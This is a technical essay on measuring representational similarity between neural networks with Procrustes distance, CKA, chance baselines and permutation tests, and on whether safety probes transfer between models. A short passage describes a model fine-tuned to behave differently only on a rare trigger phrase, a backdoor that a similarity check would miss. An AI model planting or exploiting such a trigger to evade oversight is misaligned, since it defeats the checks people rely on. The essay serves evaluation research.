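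Restricting what a measure ignores to rotations and the scale of each coordinate does not avoid the problem, because a measure that ignores both also ignores every invertible linear map. This follows from the singular value decomposition, in which every invertible matrix is the product of an orthogonal map, a rescaling of the coordinates and a second orthogonal map.

Kornblith and colleagues also give an argument based on training. If the random starting weights have no preferred direction, applying a fixed rotation to a layer's activations throughout training does not change how likely each possible course of gradient descent is, whereas a general linear map does. Separate runs should therefore differ by arbitrary rotations, but there is no such reason to expect arbitrary stretching. This argument supports ignoring rotations when comparing models, but we cannot infer from it how small the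 remaining difference will be.

### From a small residual to shared features

People usually infer that two models have the same features if the best rotation between their activations leaves a small residual. This inference relies on several unstated premises. The residual must be smaller than unrelated activations would produce, and the anchors must be representative of the inputs we care about. The variation that the rotation doesn't reproduce must contain nothing important. The directions that the rotation pairs must be features of both models, and if "shared" includes behaviour, the later layers of both models must use them in the same way.

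An exact fit over every possible input removes the worries about chance, anchors and unexplained variation. In that case Y = XQ after centring, and a probe direction w for the first model has the counterpart Q'w in the second. For each input,

y(Q'w) = xQQ'w = xw,

so the two probes give identical scores, apart from a constant that the offset can absorb. This holds for every linear readout, including probes for properties that nobody has thought to label. Training doesn't distinguish the models either. Since Q'w is as long as w, a penalty on large weights costs the same in both, and penalised logistic regression on the second model finds the rotated version of the probe that it would find on the first. An exact but non-orthogonal linear fit would also give every readout a counterpart, but penalised training might prefer a different one.

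Whether an exact fit proves that features correspond depends on how we define a feature. If features are the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, they correspond in one sense, because the rotated dictionary reconstructs the second model's activations just as accurately and with just as few directions. But an exact fit does not show that individual coordinates correspond. Suppose the first coordinate of model A measures harmfulness and the second measures how French the text is. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each coordinate of model B is an equal mixture of the two, up to sign, so no coordinate of B responds to harmfulness alone. The rotation also pairs every meaningless direction in A with one in B, so a pairing is no evidence that the direction functions as a unit in either model.

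In practice the rotation is fitted to a sample of inputs, and even a perfect fit may not hold on others. If a developer fine-tunes a copy of a model to behave differently whenever a rare phrase appears in the prompt, and the activations on all other prompts stay the same, the residual is zero on any set of anchors, however large, that lacks the phrase. A similar gap could arise by accident if the anchors come from ordinary conversation and the probe is meant to detect jailbreaks.

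A low Procrustes residual does not show that two models use a feature in the same way. Suppose we copy a model and edit the copy's weights after layer 20 so that they no longer respond to a direction u. The activations at layer 20 are identical in both models, so the residual there is zero and a probe along u works equally well on both. But steering along u changes the original's output and not the copy's. To detect this difference, we have to intervene on the models or examine how their later layers respond.

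Murphy and Brostow did this for language models. For each word, they estimated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. They fitted a rotation between two models' directions for 6,000 words, then used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words. Adding a transferred direction to the receiving model also changed the probabilities of thousands of other words, as a push towards "dog" should also favour "puppy". Across 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, these side effects had an average rank correlation with those of the receiving model's own direction of 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, and a rotation fitted to shuffled words gave no correlation. This is good evidence that language models use directions for single words in roughly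 corresponding ways. Rotations fitted to ordinary activations also transferred steering effects between models.

In the same study, vision models trained without labels or text had activations that aligned with those of other models, but the directions that influenced their outputs did not align. On a measure based on nearest neighbours, those directions agreed with other models' directions slightly less (0.140) than when the experimenters randomised the vision models' layers (0.174). So good alignment of activations may accompany alignment of the directions that influence outputs in one class of models but not in another.

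### Two counterexamples

A safety probe depends most on the premise that nothing important is left in the residual. Two constructed examples show how little one can infer about a single probe from the overall score. Both use the normalised similarity cos θ and assume so many anchors that chance correlations vanish.

In the first example, model A's activations have a total variance of 1. One direction u encodes whether a request is harmful, with half the prompts at +0.071 and the other half at −0.071, which gives u a variance of 0.005. Model B has the same activations up to a rotation, except that independent noise with the same variance replaces the values along u. The noise doesn't vary together with anything in A, so u contributes nothing to the nuclear norm of X'Y. All other directions match perfectly and contribute their full variance. Hence

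cos θ = 0.995 / 1 = 0.995.

The angular distance is only 5.7 degrees, and the best rotation with rescaling reproduces 99% of the variance. But a probe along u has an AUROC of 1 in model A and 0.5 in model B. Training a new probe on B does not help either, because B's activations contain no information about the property.

The harmfulness direction's 0.5% share of the variance would be even smaller in ordinary traffic, where harmful prompts are rarer. If a fraction p of prompts has a property and the two class means lie a distance δ apart, the property contributes a variance of p(1 − p)δ², which is largest when the classes are equally common. When only one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the variance is about 250 times smaller than that maximum, so the harmfulness direction would account for roughly 0.002% of the total. Replacing it with noise would then leave a similarity of about 0.99998.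 A good fit is therefore weaker evidence about a harmfulness probe when harmful prompts are rarer among the anchors.

In the second example, the two models have only one direction in common, which encodes the property and accounts for 1% of the variance in each. Everything else in B is independent of everything in A. The shared direction provides the only positive singular value, so cos θ = 0.01, and the best rotation with rescaling reproduces 0.01% of the variance. Although the models are almost unrelated overall, the rotation maps the shared direction in A exactly to its counterpart in B, and the carried probe has an AUROC of 1.

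Real cases should be less extreme than these examples. Harmful requests tend to differ from harmless ones in both topic and wording, so a probe that loses one source of information may still work using others. With a limited number of anchors, chance correlations would also raise the similarity in the second example and make the estimated rotation less accurate. Even with these complications, the overall fit does not show whether an individual probe will transfer.

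### When similar outputs force similar representations

The evidence for a shared representation has so far come from activations. Klabunde and colleagues note that if two models give different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the difference. Matching outputs generally don't show that the activations match, since networks can compute the same output in different ways, but a theorem supports this inference for the last layer.

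Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that compute the probability of an answer y, such as the next token, from the dot product of two vectors. One is the final representation f(x) of the input, and the other is a vector g(y) for the answer, called its *unembedding*. The probability of y is proportional to the exponential of f(x) · g(y). Most language models have this form. For any two tokens a and b,

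log p(a|x) − log p(b|x) = f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)).

If two models assign the same probabilities, the left-hand side is the same in both, and so is the right-hand side. Choose d pairs of tokens, where d is the width, and let the differences g(a) − g(b) form the columns of a matrix G₁ for the first model and G₂ for the second. Then G₁'f₁(x) = G₂'f₂(x). If both matrices are invertible,

f₁(x) = (G₁')⁻¹G₂' f₂(x),

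and the matrix in front of f₂(x) is the same for every input. Equal outputs therefore force the final representations to agree up to an invertible linear map. The invertibility assumption, known as the *diversity condition*, requires at least d + 1 possible answers, which language models easily satisfy because their vocabularies are much larger than their widths.

The theorem guarantees a linear map, which need not be a rotation, because multiplying f by any invertible matrix and compensating in g leaves the probabilities unchanged. But if RMSNorm comes last and we fold its gains into the unembeddings, every f(x) has the same length. A linear map that preserves this length over a sufficiently varied set of inputs must be orthogonal. If two models had exactly equal outputs and equal widths, an orthogonal map would therefore fit their normalised final activations without error.

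Real models never have exactly equal outputs, and the conclusion can fail when their outputs are only close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is zero for identical distributions, and ordinary training in effect minimises it. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that it can be arbitrarily small while no linear map brings the representations close. Their construction places a cluster of inputs near each answer's unembedding and then changes which clusters are neighbours. When the unembeddings are long, the model gives almost all the probability to one answer, so changing the order of the remaining answers hardly affects the divergence, although that order determines the geometry. As they increased the length of the unembeddings from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while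 the mean CCA correlation never exceeded 0.001.

They looked for the same effect in image classifiers with two-dimensional final representations. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This shows that models with similar test losses can have different representations. It does not illustrate the stronger theorem about models with nearly identical outputs, because the KL divergence between these two was over 1. Two dimensions also leave unusually little room for every cluster to have the right neighbours. In further experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

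Closeness in *logits*, the scores f(x) · g(y) before conversion into probabilities, does guarantee similar representations. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) prove that a small average squared difference between two models' logits forces a high mean CCA correlation between their final representations. They also prove that if a linear probe reads a concept exactly from one model, some linear probe reads it from the other with an error at most proportional to that average squared difference. The constant of proportionality is large when the probe depends on directions along which the unembeddings hardly vary, so the guarantee is weakest for concepts that have little influence on the next token.

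Combining this with the KL divergence does not give a useful result for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The KL divergence bounds the logit distance if every answer has a probability of at least τ, and the bound is the divergence multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ. With that vocabulary, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million, and no realistic divergence is small enough to offset it.

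The 2026 paper also shows that the gap matters in practice. The experimenters trained teacher networks to classify birds while keeping an attribute such as crest colour linearly readable from a ten-dimensional final representation. They then trained student networks to imitate the teachers' outputs. Students that minimised the KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as their teachers, but linear probes for the attribute scored barely above the chance rate of one in 33. Probes did much better on students that minimised the absolute difference in logits, with accuracy 17 percentage points below the teachers'. The test used only the final layer, so the attribute may have survived in earlier layers of the students trained on KL divergence.

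Most probes read from earlier layers, to which these theorems don't apply. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove a result for intermediate layers under an additional condition. Suppose that two models agree on their outputs, and that the layers after the one in question stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. An orthogonal map, with a shift if necessary, then relates the two models' intermediate activations up to an error proportional to √(2L + L²). The map is exact if the later layers preserve distances exactly (L = 0). The guarantee weakens quickly as L grows. The square root is already 0.14 at L = 0.01, and it is 0.46 at L = 0.1. The condition is hard to check in a large model, and next-token prediction doesn't obviously require it.

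They also compared two small pretrained Pythia language models from different training runs. The average error, as a fraction of the cloud's diameter, was 0.219 when the map could only reorder coordinates and flip signs, 0.150 with an orthogonal map and rescaling, and 0.131 with a general linear map, so most of the improvement came from rotation. They then tried to match individual directions without a fitted rotation, using independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in each model separately. This achieved only a quarter of the improvement that the rotation had. Individual directions were therefore hard to match by their statistics alone, even though a rotation aligned the models fairly well.

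All these results concern agreement between models, which doesn't show that the models are right. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes matching another learned representation from recovering the factors that generated the data. Two models might share a direction that separates alarming words from mild ones. A probe for harmful requests built on that direction would transfer perfectly between the models and make the same mistakes in both.

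### Procrustes distance and the average probe

The counterexamples show that the overall fit does not determine how well a particular probe performs, but Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams show that it does constrain the average over many probes. They assign a target number to each of the n inputs and fit the best linear readout of these targets in each model, with a penalty on large weights. They then average the squared difference between the two models' predictions over random targets that are uncorrelated across inputs. Linear CKA is a normalised version of the average agreement between such readouts. The same method gives CCA if they penalise large predictions instead of large weights.

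For the normalised Procrustes distance D, and a penalty scaled to each model's total variance, their result becomes

D⁴/R ≤ average squared difference ≤ (4D² − D⁴)/R.

Here R is the effective number of dimensions in which the two models' tables of dot products differ, and it is at least 2. If D is small, the readouts must agree well on average. Good average agreement implies a small D only if R is also small. Models that differ slightly in very many dimensions can have a large Procrustes distance and still produce similar readouts on average.

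The first counterexample satisfies this theorem, with D² = 0.01 and R = 2. The average squared difference is 0.00005, which is the smallest value the bound allows, and the largest possible value is 2. The failed harmfulness probe hardly affects the average, because random targets seldom resemble the division into harmful and harmless prompts. The penalty also shrinks readouts from low-variance directions, so the theorem gives little weight to the kind of direction that the example destroys.

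Harvey and colleagues suggest other ways to choose the targets. One is to find the targets on which the two models agree least, which amounts to finding the smallest eigenvalue of an n × n matrix. Another is to fix the targets in advance. If they are the labels "harmful" and "harmless", the comparison measures how well the two models' readouts agree on harmfulness, even if harmfulness accounts for little of the total variance.

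## How well unrelated representations fit by chance

A small residual is evidence of a shared representation only if unrelated activations would leave a larger one. Unrelated activations can also fit well, because we fit the rotation to the data, and a rotation in thousands of dimensions has many free parameters.

### Four points with the wrong partners

The effect already appears in two dimensions. In the four-point example, a quarter turn took the cross X exactly onto Y. Now move every row of Y up one place, and the first row to the bottom, so that every point of X has the wrong partner. The rows of Y become (−1, 0), (0, −2), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and

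X'Y = [−4, 0; 0, −4].

Both singular values are 4, so the normalised similarity cos θ is 8/10 = 0.8. The best orthogonal map is a half turn, which aligns the long arms of X with the short arms of Y. Although every pair is wrong, the rotated and rescaled X still reproduces 64% of the variation in Y.

There are 24 ways to pair the points. Four of them, including the correct one, give a similarity of 1, because the cross looks the same after a half turn or a reflection in either axis. Another four give 0.8, and the remaining 16 give 0.5, for an average of 0.63. Even a perfect fit is weak evidence here, since one in six random pairings produces it.

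### Width

An orthogonal map in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, or about 8.4 million when d is 4,096. Five hundred anchors give it only about 2 million numbers to fit, so it can easily overfit.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculate how strongly two unrelated models will appear to vary together. Let C = X'Y/(n − 1) be the sample cross-covariance of the centred activations. Suppose that the anchors are independent draws, that X and Y are independent of each other, and that the coordinates within each model are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The true cross-covariance is then zero, but the expected value of |C|² is

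d₁d₂/(n − 1),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two widths. The reason is that each entry of C is a sample covariance between two unrelated coordinates, with an expected square of 1/(n − 1), and there are d₁d₂ entries. For two models of width 4,096 and 500 anchors, the total is about 33,600. Two models that were exact rotated copies of each other would have a true value of only 4,096.

Linear CKA divides |C|² by a measure of each model's own variation, so its chance level is about d/n when there are many anchors. Gröger and colleagues argue that Procrustes similarity has a baseline of the same order, since it also depends on the dot products between all pairs of inputs, and they confirm in simulations that this baseline grows with width. More exactly, the explained variance cos²θ is of order d/n, while the similarity cos θ grows with the square root of d/n, so the same chance fit looks stronger when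 reported as cos θ.

Random matrix theory gives the chance similarity of two independent clouds of normally distributed points with equal variance in every direction. With n anchors and d dimensions, it is about 0.85√(d/n) when n is much larger than d, and about 1 − n/(4d) when n is smaller than d. The table applies these results to two models of width 4,096. Its last column gives the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common by chance, which is 10/(n − 1) at any width.

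| Anchors | Procrustes similarity cos θ | Explained variance | Linear CKA | Shared nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.97 | 94% | 0.89 | 2.0% |
| 4,096 | 0.75 | 56% | 0.50 | 0.24% |
| 40,960 | 0.27 | 7% | 0.09 | 0.02% |
| 409,600 | 0.08 | 0.7% | 0.01 | 0.002% |

Random points in a very high-dimensional space are all nearly the same distance apart, so any two sets of these points have nearly the same shape. This explains the surprising result in the first row.

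Gröger and colleagues consider two models that share part of their signal, so that their true CKA is below 1. If the number of anchors stays fixed while the width grows, the measured CKA again approaches 1, regardless of the true value. A comparison of small and large models on the same 1,000 prompts can therefore show similarity rising with size when only the width has changed.

Real activations should fit less well by chance than the table suggests, by an amount that depends on the model, because most of their variance lies in relatively few directions. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) compared two ResNet-50 image classifiers and found that the overestimate of similarity depended on how quickly the variance falls off from one direction to the next. Two pairs of models with the same width and the same anchors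 can therefore have different chance levels, so no formula in d and n alone will correct both.

Pospisil and colleagues also prove bounds on the error of the usual estimate, which applies the Procrustes formula to the sample. In the worst case, the error falls no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of anchors, so halving it takes at least four times as many anchors. If the width doubles, keeping the error the same takes at least twice as many anchors in their worst example, and four times as many are always enough, up to logarithmic factors. The estimate overstates similarity most when the true similarity is low.

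One proposed estimator of the nuclear norm has less bias. The nuclear norm is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of ΣΣ', where Σ is the true cross-covariance. Sums of whole-number powers of these eigenvalues can be estimated without bias, so the method approximates the square root by a polynomial and combines those estimates. The user sets a limit on the bias, and a tighter limit makes the estimate more variable. In simulations, the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value only 2.3% of the time.

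The new estimator had mixed results on recordings from mouse visual cortex. To create a case with a true similarity of zero, Pospisil and colleagues compared different neurons responding to different images. The usual estimate was well above zero, and the new one was correct. When they compared the same neurons on repeated showings of the same images, where the true similarity is 1, the usual estimate was better. For separate groups of 40 neurons and 400 images, the confidence intervals covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, and they narrowed to roughly 0.25 to 0.75 with all 2,800 images.

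For language models, the simplest remedy for chance fit is usually to use far more anchors than dimensions. A model gives the same activations every time it processes a text, and running another 100,000 prompts takes little compute. This is harder with animals, because neurons are noisy and a laboratory can show an animal only so many images.

### Searching over layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare all pairs and report the best. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best would lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the average.

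Scores for neighbouring layers are far from independent, which reduces the effect. Gröger and colleagues prove a bound that does not require independence. If chance scores have mean μ and their upper tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected maximum over M layer pairs is at most

μ + 3σ√(log M).

The bound grows slowly with depth. Doubling the depth of two 32-layer models quadruples M but raises √(log M) by only about 10%. With wide models and many anchors, σ is also small because the chance similarity varies little from one sample to the next. Width is then likely to have a much larger effect than the search. The two effects add up, however, since deeper models are usually wider as well.

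The chance correction has to apply to the highest score across all layer pairs, because correcting each pair separately is not enough. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated models with between 2 and 128 layers, and the highest CKA score rose with depth even after they had corrected every score for its own chance level.

### A permutation test

Shuffling the pairing between two models' activations destroys any relation between them but leaves each model's own cloud of points unchanged. The shuffled scores, called the *permutation null*, therefore show what the models' actual widths, variances and layer counts produce by chance. Gröger and colleagues build their test on this idea. The version below adds a separate set of anchors for measuring the fit:

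1. Divide the anchors into a fitting set and a test set. For each pair of layers, compute the means, the scale factor and the best orthogonal map from the fitting set alone.
2. Apply each map to the test set and compute the explained variance. Record the highest value over all pairs of layers.
3. Shuffle the second model's rows within each set, using the same shuffle for all of its layers. Refit every map, repeat the whole layer search, and record the highest value again.
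4. Repeat step 3 K times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles.
5. Count the shuffles that scored at least as high as the real pairing, add 1, and divide by K + 1. This is the p-value.

If three of 200 shuffles match or beat the real score, the p-value is 4/201, or about 0.02. The real pairing is counted in both the numerator and the denominator because, if the representations are unrelated, it is just one more random pairing. With 200 shuffles, the p-value therefore cannot be lower than 1/201. Testing many pairs of models also requires a correction for the number of tests.

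Measuring similarity on anchors that were not used to fit the rotation removes the overfitting from the score. Two unrelated models that reach a similarity of 0.97 on 500 fitting anchors, as in the table, would have an explained variance of about −94% on new ones, because the rotated activations only add noise to the prediction. But a rotation estimated from few anchors is also inaccurate for related models, so the similarity tends to be too high on the fitting set and too low on the test set. If these two values are far apart, there are too few anchors to estimate the true similarity precisely.

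The test requires that the anchors be interchangeable if the models are unrelated. Tokens from the same document are not interchangeable, because they resemble one another in both models. If 100 documents supply 1,000 tokens each, the sample contains much less independent information than 100,000 separate prompts, and shuffling individual tokens underestimates the chance level. Gröger and colleagues advise shuffling in ways that preserve such groups, for example by moving whole blocks. A restricted shuffle can also test a narrower hypothesis. If we shuffle harmful prompts only among harmful ones and harmless prompts only among harmless ones, a significant result means the models agree on more than the difference between the two classes.

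The procedure takes a lot of computation for Procrustes alignment, because each shuffle changes X'Y and so requires a new singular value decomposition for every pair of layers. For two 32-layer models, 200 shuffles require more than 200,000 decompositions. CKA takes much less computation, because a shuffle only reorders a table of dot products already in memory. Reducing the number of candidate layers beforehand, using anchors that the test does not use, avoids most of the computation.

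Later work uses similar controls for narrower purposes, such as random rotations or maps fitted to shuffled pairs when repairing a monitor, and matched noise when comparing sparse autoencoders.

### Significance and size

A low p-value shows only that two models are related in some way. Suppose all they share is a representation of prompt length. With enough anchors, the test will still reject the hypothesis of no relation, although the models may differ in everything a safety probe could use. Any two networks that respond to the same inputs are likely to share at least this much.

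To measure the size of the agreement, Gröger and colleagues rescale the score so that the chance threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match remains 1. If s is the observed similarity and τ is the value that only 5% of chance scores exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A similarity of 0.98 with a threshold of 0.97 and a similarity of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10 both give a calibrated score of 0.33. The calibrated score is useful for comparing models of different sizes, but it is not an estimate of what the similarity would be with unlimited anchors.

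They compared 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, and found agreement significant at the 5% level in every pair. Most pairs had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with the 500 shuffles they used, so the p-values could not distinguish pairs with strong agreement from pairs with hardly any.

### What remains between image and language models

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even between models trained on images and models trained on text. Their evidence was that similarity scores rose with capability. More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, so the scores might have risen even if the representations had not converged.

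Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,024 images and their accompanying texts, using language models from three families and vision models from five. The number of dimensions ranged from about a fifth of the number of anchors to eight times that number. For each similarity measure, they correlated the score with the language model's capability. They computed Procrustes distance for only one vision family because of the computation required, and its correlation fell from 0.89 before calibration to 0.39 after. The correlation for linear CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the one for shared nearest neighbours hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

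They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in their overall geometry. The similarity does not extend to exact distances, even between near neighbours. On a version of CKA that depends almost entirely on the distances between very close points, most pairs of models scored no higher than chance.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA and Procrustes distance are global and depend on them. To separate the two, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances, the number of links shared by two models' *minimum spanning trees*. A model's minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length.

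On the same kind of data, with 204 pairs of models, this overlap also rose with capability after calibration. It was significant for every pair, and its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour measure was 0.968. You et al. then weighted each shared link or neighbour less the more its distance differed between the two models. At an intermediate setting, where a 10% difference in distance reduces the weight to about 0.39, the local measure kept 39% of its original value and the global one 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both kept less than 6%. The weights can only lower the scores, but the increase with capability also flattened. They found the same pattern between video and text.

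This is good evidence that agreement disappears more because distances are required to match than because of the scale of the comparison. It is weaker evidence for global agreement, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. Much of the correlation of 0.968 may therefore come from links that both measures count.

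Both papers suggest that the Procrustes residual can be large even when two models agree well about which inputs belong together, because the residual depends on exact distances. Neither paper shows that agreement between two language models is mostly chance, because a picture and its caption contain different information, whereas two language models can process identical text. Agreement about neighbours also does not guarantee that a linear probe will transfer, since a probe needs a single direction that separates the classes across the whole space.

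### Whether the distance tracks what models can do

Even a similarity well above chance may have little to do with how models perform. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether representations that are further apart also differ more in some measurable ability. They used the representation with the highest accuracy on a task as the reference and measured how much each of the others differed from it in distance and in accuracy. They then computed the rank correlation between the two differences.

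The table gives these correlations for BERT, an early transformer language model. PWCCA is a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations. The first three rows use the accuracy of linear probes, and the rest use the accuracy of whole models on a language inference task with unusual examples designed to expose shortcuts.

| What varies | Ability | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
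|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Probe for question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Layer and pretraining seed | Probe for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Probe for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Both seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Both seeds | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

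Procrustes distance is always close to the best measure, and its average of 0.580 is slightly above those of CKA (0.557) and PWCCA (0.544). The values vary much more between rows than between measures. The high values at the top come from sets that mix different layers or remove parts of the activations, so the representations differ greatly. In the last two rows, the models differ only in their random seeds, with the same architecture and training data, and no measure predicts their accuracy well. The measures also did poorly at predicting the accuracy of 100 small image classifiers on corrupted images, where Procrustes distance had a correlation of 0.06. Anyone deciding whether to reuse a probe is more likely to compare similar models than different layers.

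In another experiment, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with those of least variance, until the distance from the original exceeded the typical distance between two training runs with different seeds. Procrustes distance passed this threshold only after they had deleted about 85% of the components, when the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 70%. Guessing would give 50%, so the probe had lost a third of its advantage over chance. CKA passed the threshold at 97% of components deleted, with accuracy at 63%. PWCCA passed it at 55%, with accuracy at 75%, but PWCCA is so sensitive to the random seed that it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two training runs than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same run.

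A larger benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), supports the view that Procrustes distance is a good general choice but not the best for any particular purpose. *ReSi* compared 24 similarity measures on six tests covering language, vision and graph networks, and Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half. No measure did well on everything; CKA came first for language models but eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs.

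The benchmark results also depend heavily on normalisation. One test assessed how well the measures distinguished BERT models trained on correct labels from models trained on partly or wholly random ones. Procrustes distance scored 0.49 out of 1 when the experimenters first scaled all activation matrices to the same total size, and 0.86 when they left the sizes alone. On a graph network, scaling improved the results instead, and the correlation between Procrustes distance and differences in the networks' outputs was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without it.

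## A test case: rotations between Pythia models trained from different seeds

*Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026) claims that transformers trained from different random seeds learn the same features and differ only by a rotation of the residual stream. Most of the evidence concerns how well a sparse autoencoder built for one model works on another.

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is active in a given activation, and a decoder, which reconstructs the activation by adding up the features' directions, weighted by those strengths. The usual score is the fraction of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains.

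### Two sets of models

The first set consists of five two-layer transformers, each with 104,000 parameters and a width of 64. They read strings of three kinds of bracket and track how deeply the brackets are nested and whether the string is still valid. Four of the models reuse the first model's trained input and output weights, so the five are not fully independent. Five more models without shared weights gave similar results.

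The second set is nine Pythia-70m language models, each with six layers and a width of 512. They differ in their random seeds and share no weights.

McCann trained an SAE at each of several points in one model's residual stream and ran it on the other models' activations for the same inputs. The reconstructions were worse than predicting the mean at every internal point of the bracket models, and from the second block onwards in Pythia. McCann then fitted an orthogonal map between each pair of models on a single batch of activations and ran the same SAEs on the rotated activations.

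| | Bracket models | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, no rotation | Negative at all internal points | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Explained variance of matched random noise | 0.94 to 0.98 | Not reported |
| Correlation of feature firing, no rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of feature firing after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
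| Distance of the rotation from the identity | 9.4 to 10.7 | 31.99 on average |
| Same distance for a random rotation | 11.31 | 32.00 |

The improvement is large, but a difference between the two models' mean activations could produce negative scores even without a rotation. Suppose an SAE returned the first model's mean activation for every input to the second model. Its explained variance would be −(g/s)², where g is the distance between the two means and s is the typical distance of the second model's activations from their own mean. If g is 1.4 times s, the score is about −2. The Procrustes fit uses centred activations, so some of the improvement may come from correcting the mean. Shifting the mean without rotating the activations would show how much.

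### A uniformly random rotation

McCann particularly invites readers to scrutinize the claim that the fitted rotation R is statistically indistinguishable from one drawn uniformly at random from all possible rotations (the *Haar distribution*).

The simplest evidence is the distance between R and the identity matrix I. For any orthogonal matrix,

|R − I|² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

and tr(R)/d is the average cosine between a direction and its rotated image. A random rotation in many dimensions sends almost every direction to one nearly perpendicular to it. The trace is then close to zero and the distance close to √(2d), which is 32.00 for Pythia. The average over 56 fits was 31.99. In the bracket models the distance is a little shorter, which corresponds to an average cosine between 0.11 and 0.31. McCann attributes this to the shared input and output weights, which hold some directions in place.

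McCann also examined the eigenvalues of R, which are complex numbers on the unit circle whose angles show how far R turns the space in different planes. The 28,672 angles from all 56 Pythia fits matched those of random rotations (p = 1.000). R is also not close to a reordering of coordinates, since the nearest one was at a distance of 29.6.

None of this is evidence about whether the models have the same features. Suppose Q is the best orthogonal map from X to Y, where X and Y are any two activation matrices, even unrelated ones. If we turn Y by a random rotation P, the best map becomes QP. A fixed rotation followed by a uniformly random one is uniformly random, so the fitted map looks random whatever X and Y contain. Independent random starting weights have the same effect as P. As long as training has no strong preference for particular axes, two models that had learned nothing in common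 would also produce a random-looking R.

The tests are also less demanding than they appear. The orthogonal map that moves each coordinate's value to the next coordinate, and the last value to the first, is not random, but it would pass both the distance and eigenvalue tests. Its trace is zero, so its distance from the identity is exactly 32 when d is 512, and its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the circle. The check against reorderings excludes this map, but not the same map expressed in different axes. The p-value of 1.000 in fit after fit arises because the eigenvalue test assumes independent values, whereas the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel one another and spread out more evenly than independent values would. If the test's assumptions held, the p-values would be scattered between 0 and 1, so repeated values of 1.000 are not a sign of exceptionally strong agreement.

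Low-variance directions also make the trace and eigenvalues of R harder to interpret, because both count every direction equally, even if the activations hardly vary along it. The anchors provide little information about how to map these directions, so noise largely determines that part of the rotation.

McCann repeated the analysis within a single training run, comparing a Pythia model at steps 3,000 and 143,000. At layer 3, the SAE scored 0.907 on the activations it was trained on, −0.86 on those from the other checkpoint, and 0.73 after rotation. The distance of R from the identity was 16.81, about half the random value. This corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72, so a typical direction had moved by roughly 44 degrees. McCann instead describes the distance as covering half the orthogonal group. McCann is rightly cautious about the result, because it comes from one layer of one model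 at one pair of checkpoints.

### Explained variance and matched noise

The explained variance after rotation compares a rotated activation with its own reconstruction. Unlike the Procrustes residual, it does not use the first model's activation for the same input. Suppose the second model had the same cloud of activations as the first but assigned them to the wrong inputs, so that recipes had the activations that legal contracts have in the first model. Any rotation that laid one cloud over the other would still produce an excellent score.

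As a control, McCann generated normally distributed random points with the same mean and covariance as the activations of the bracket models, and the SAE reconstructed them with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. McCann uses this to show how poorly the SAE reconstructs the unrotated activations, which score lower than random noise. The noise is also a baseline for the rotated activations, for which the SAE leaves 1.0% to 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2% to 6% for the noise. The rotated activations probably contain something that the noise lacks, but most of the recovery requires only that the two sets of activations have similar means and covariances.

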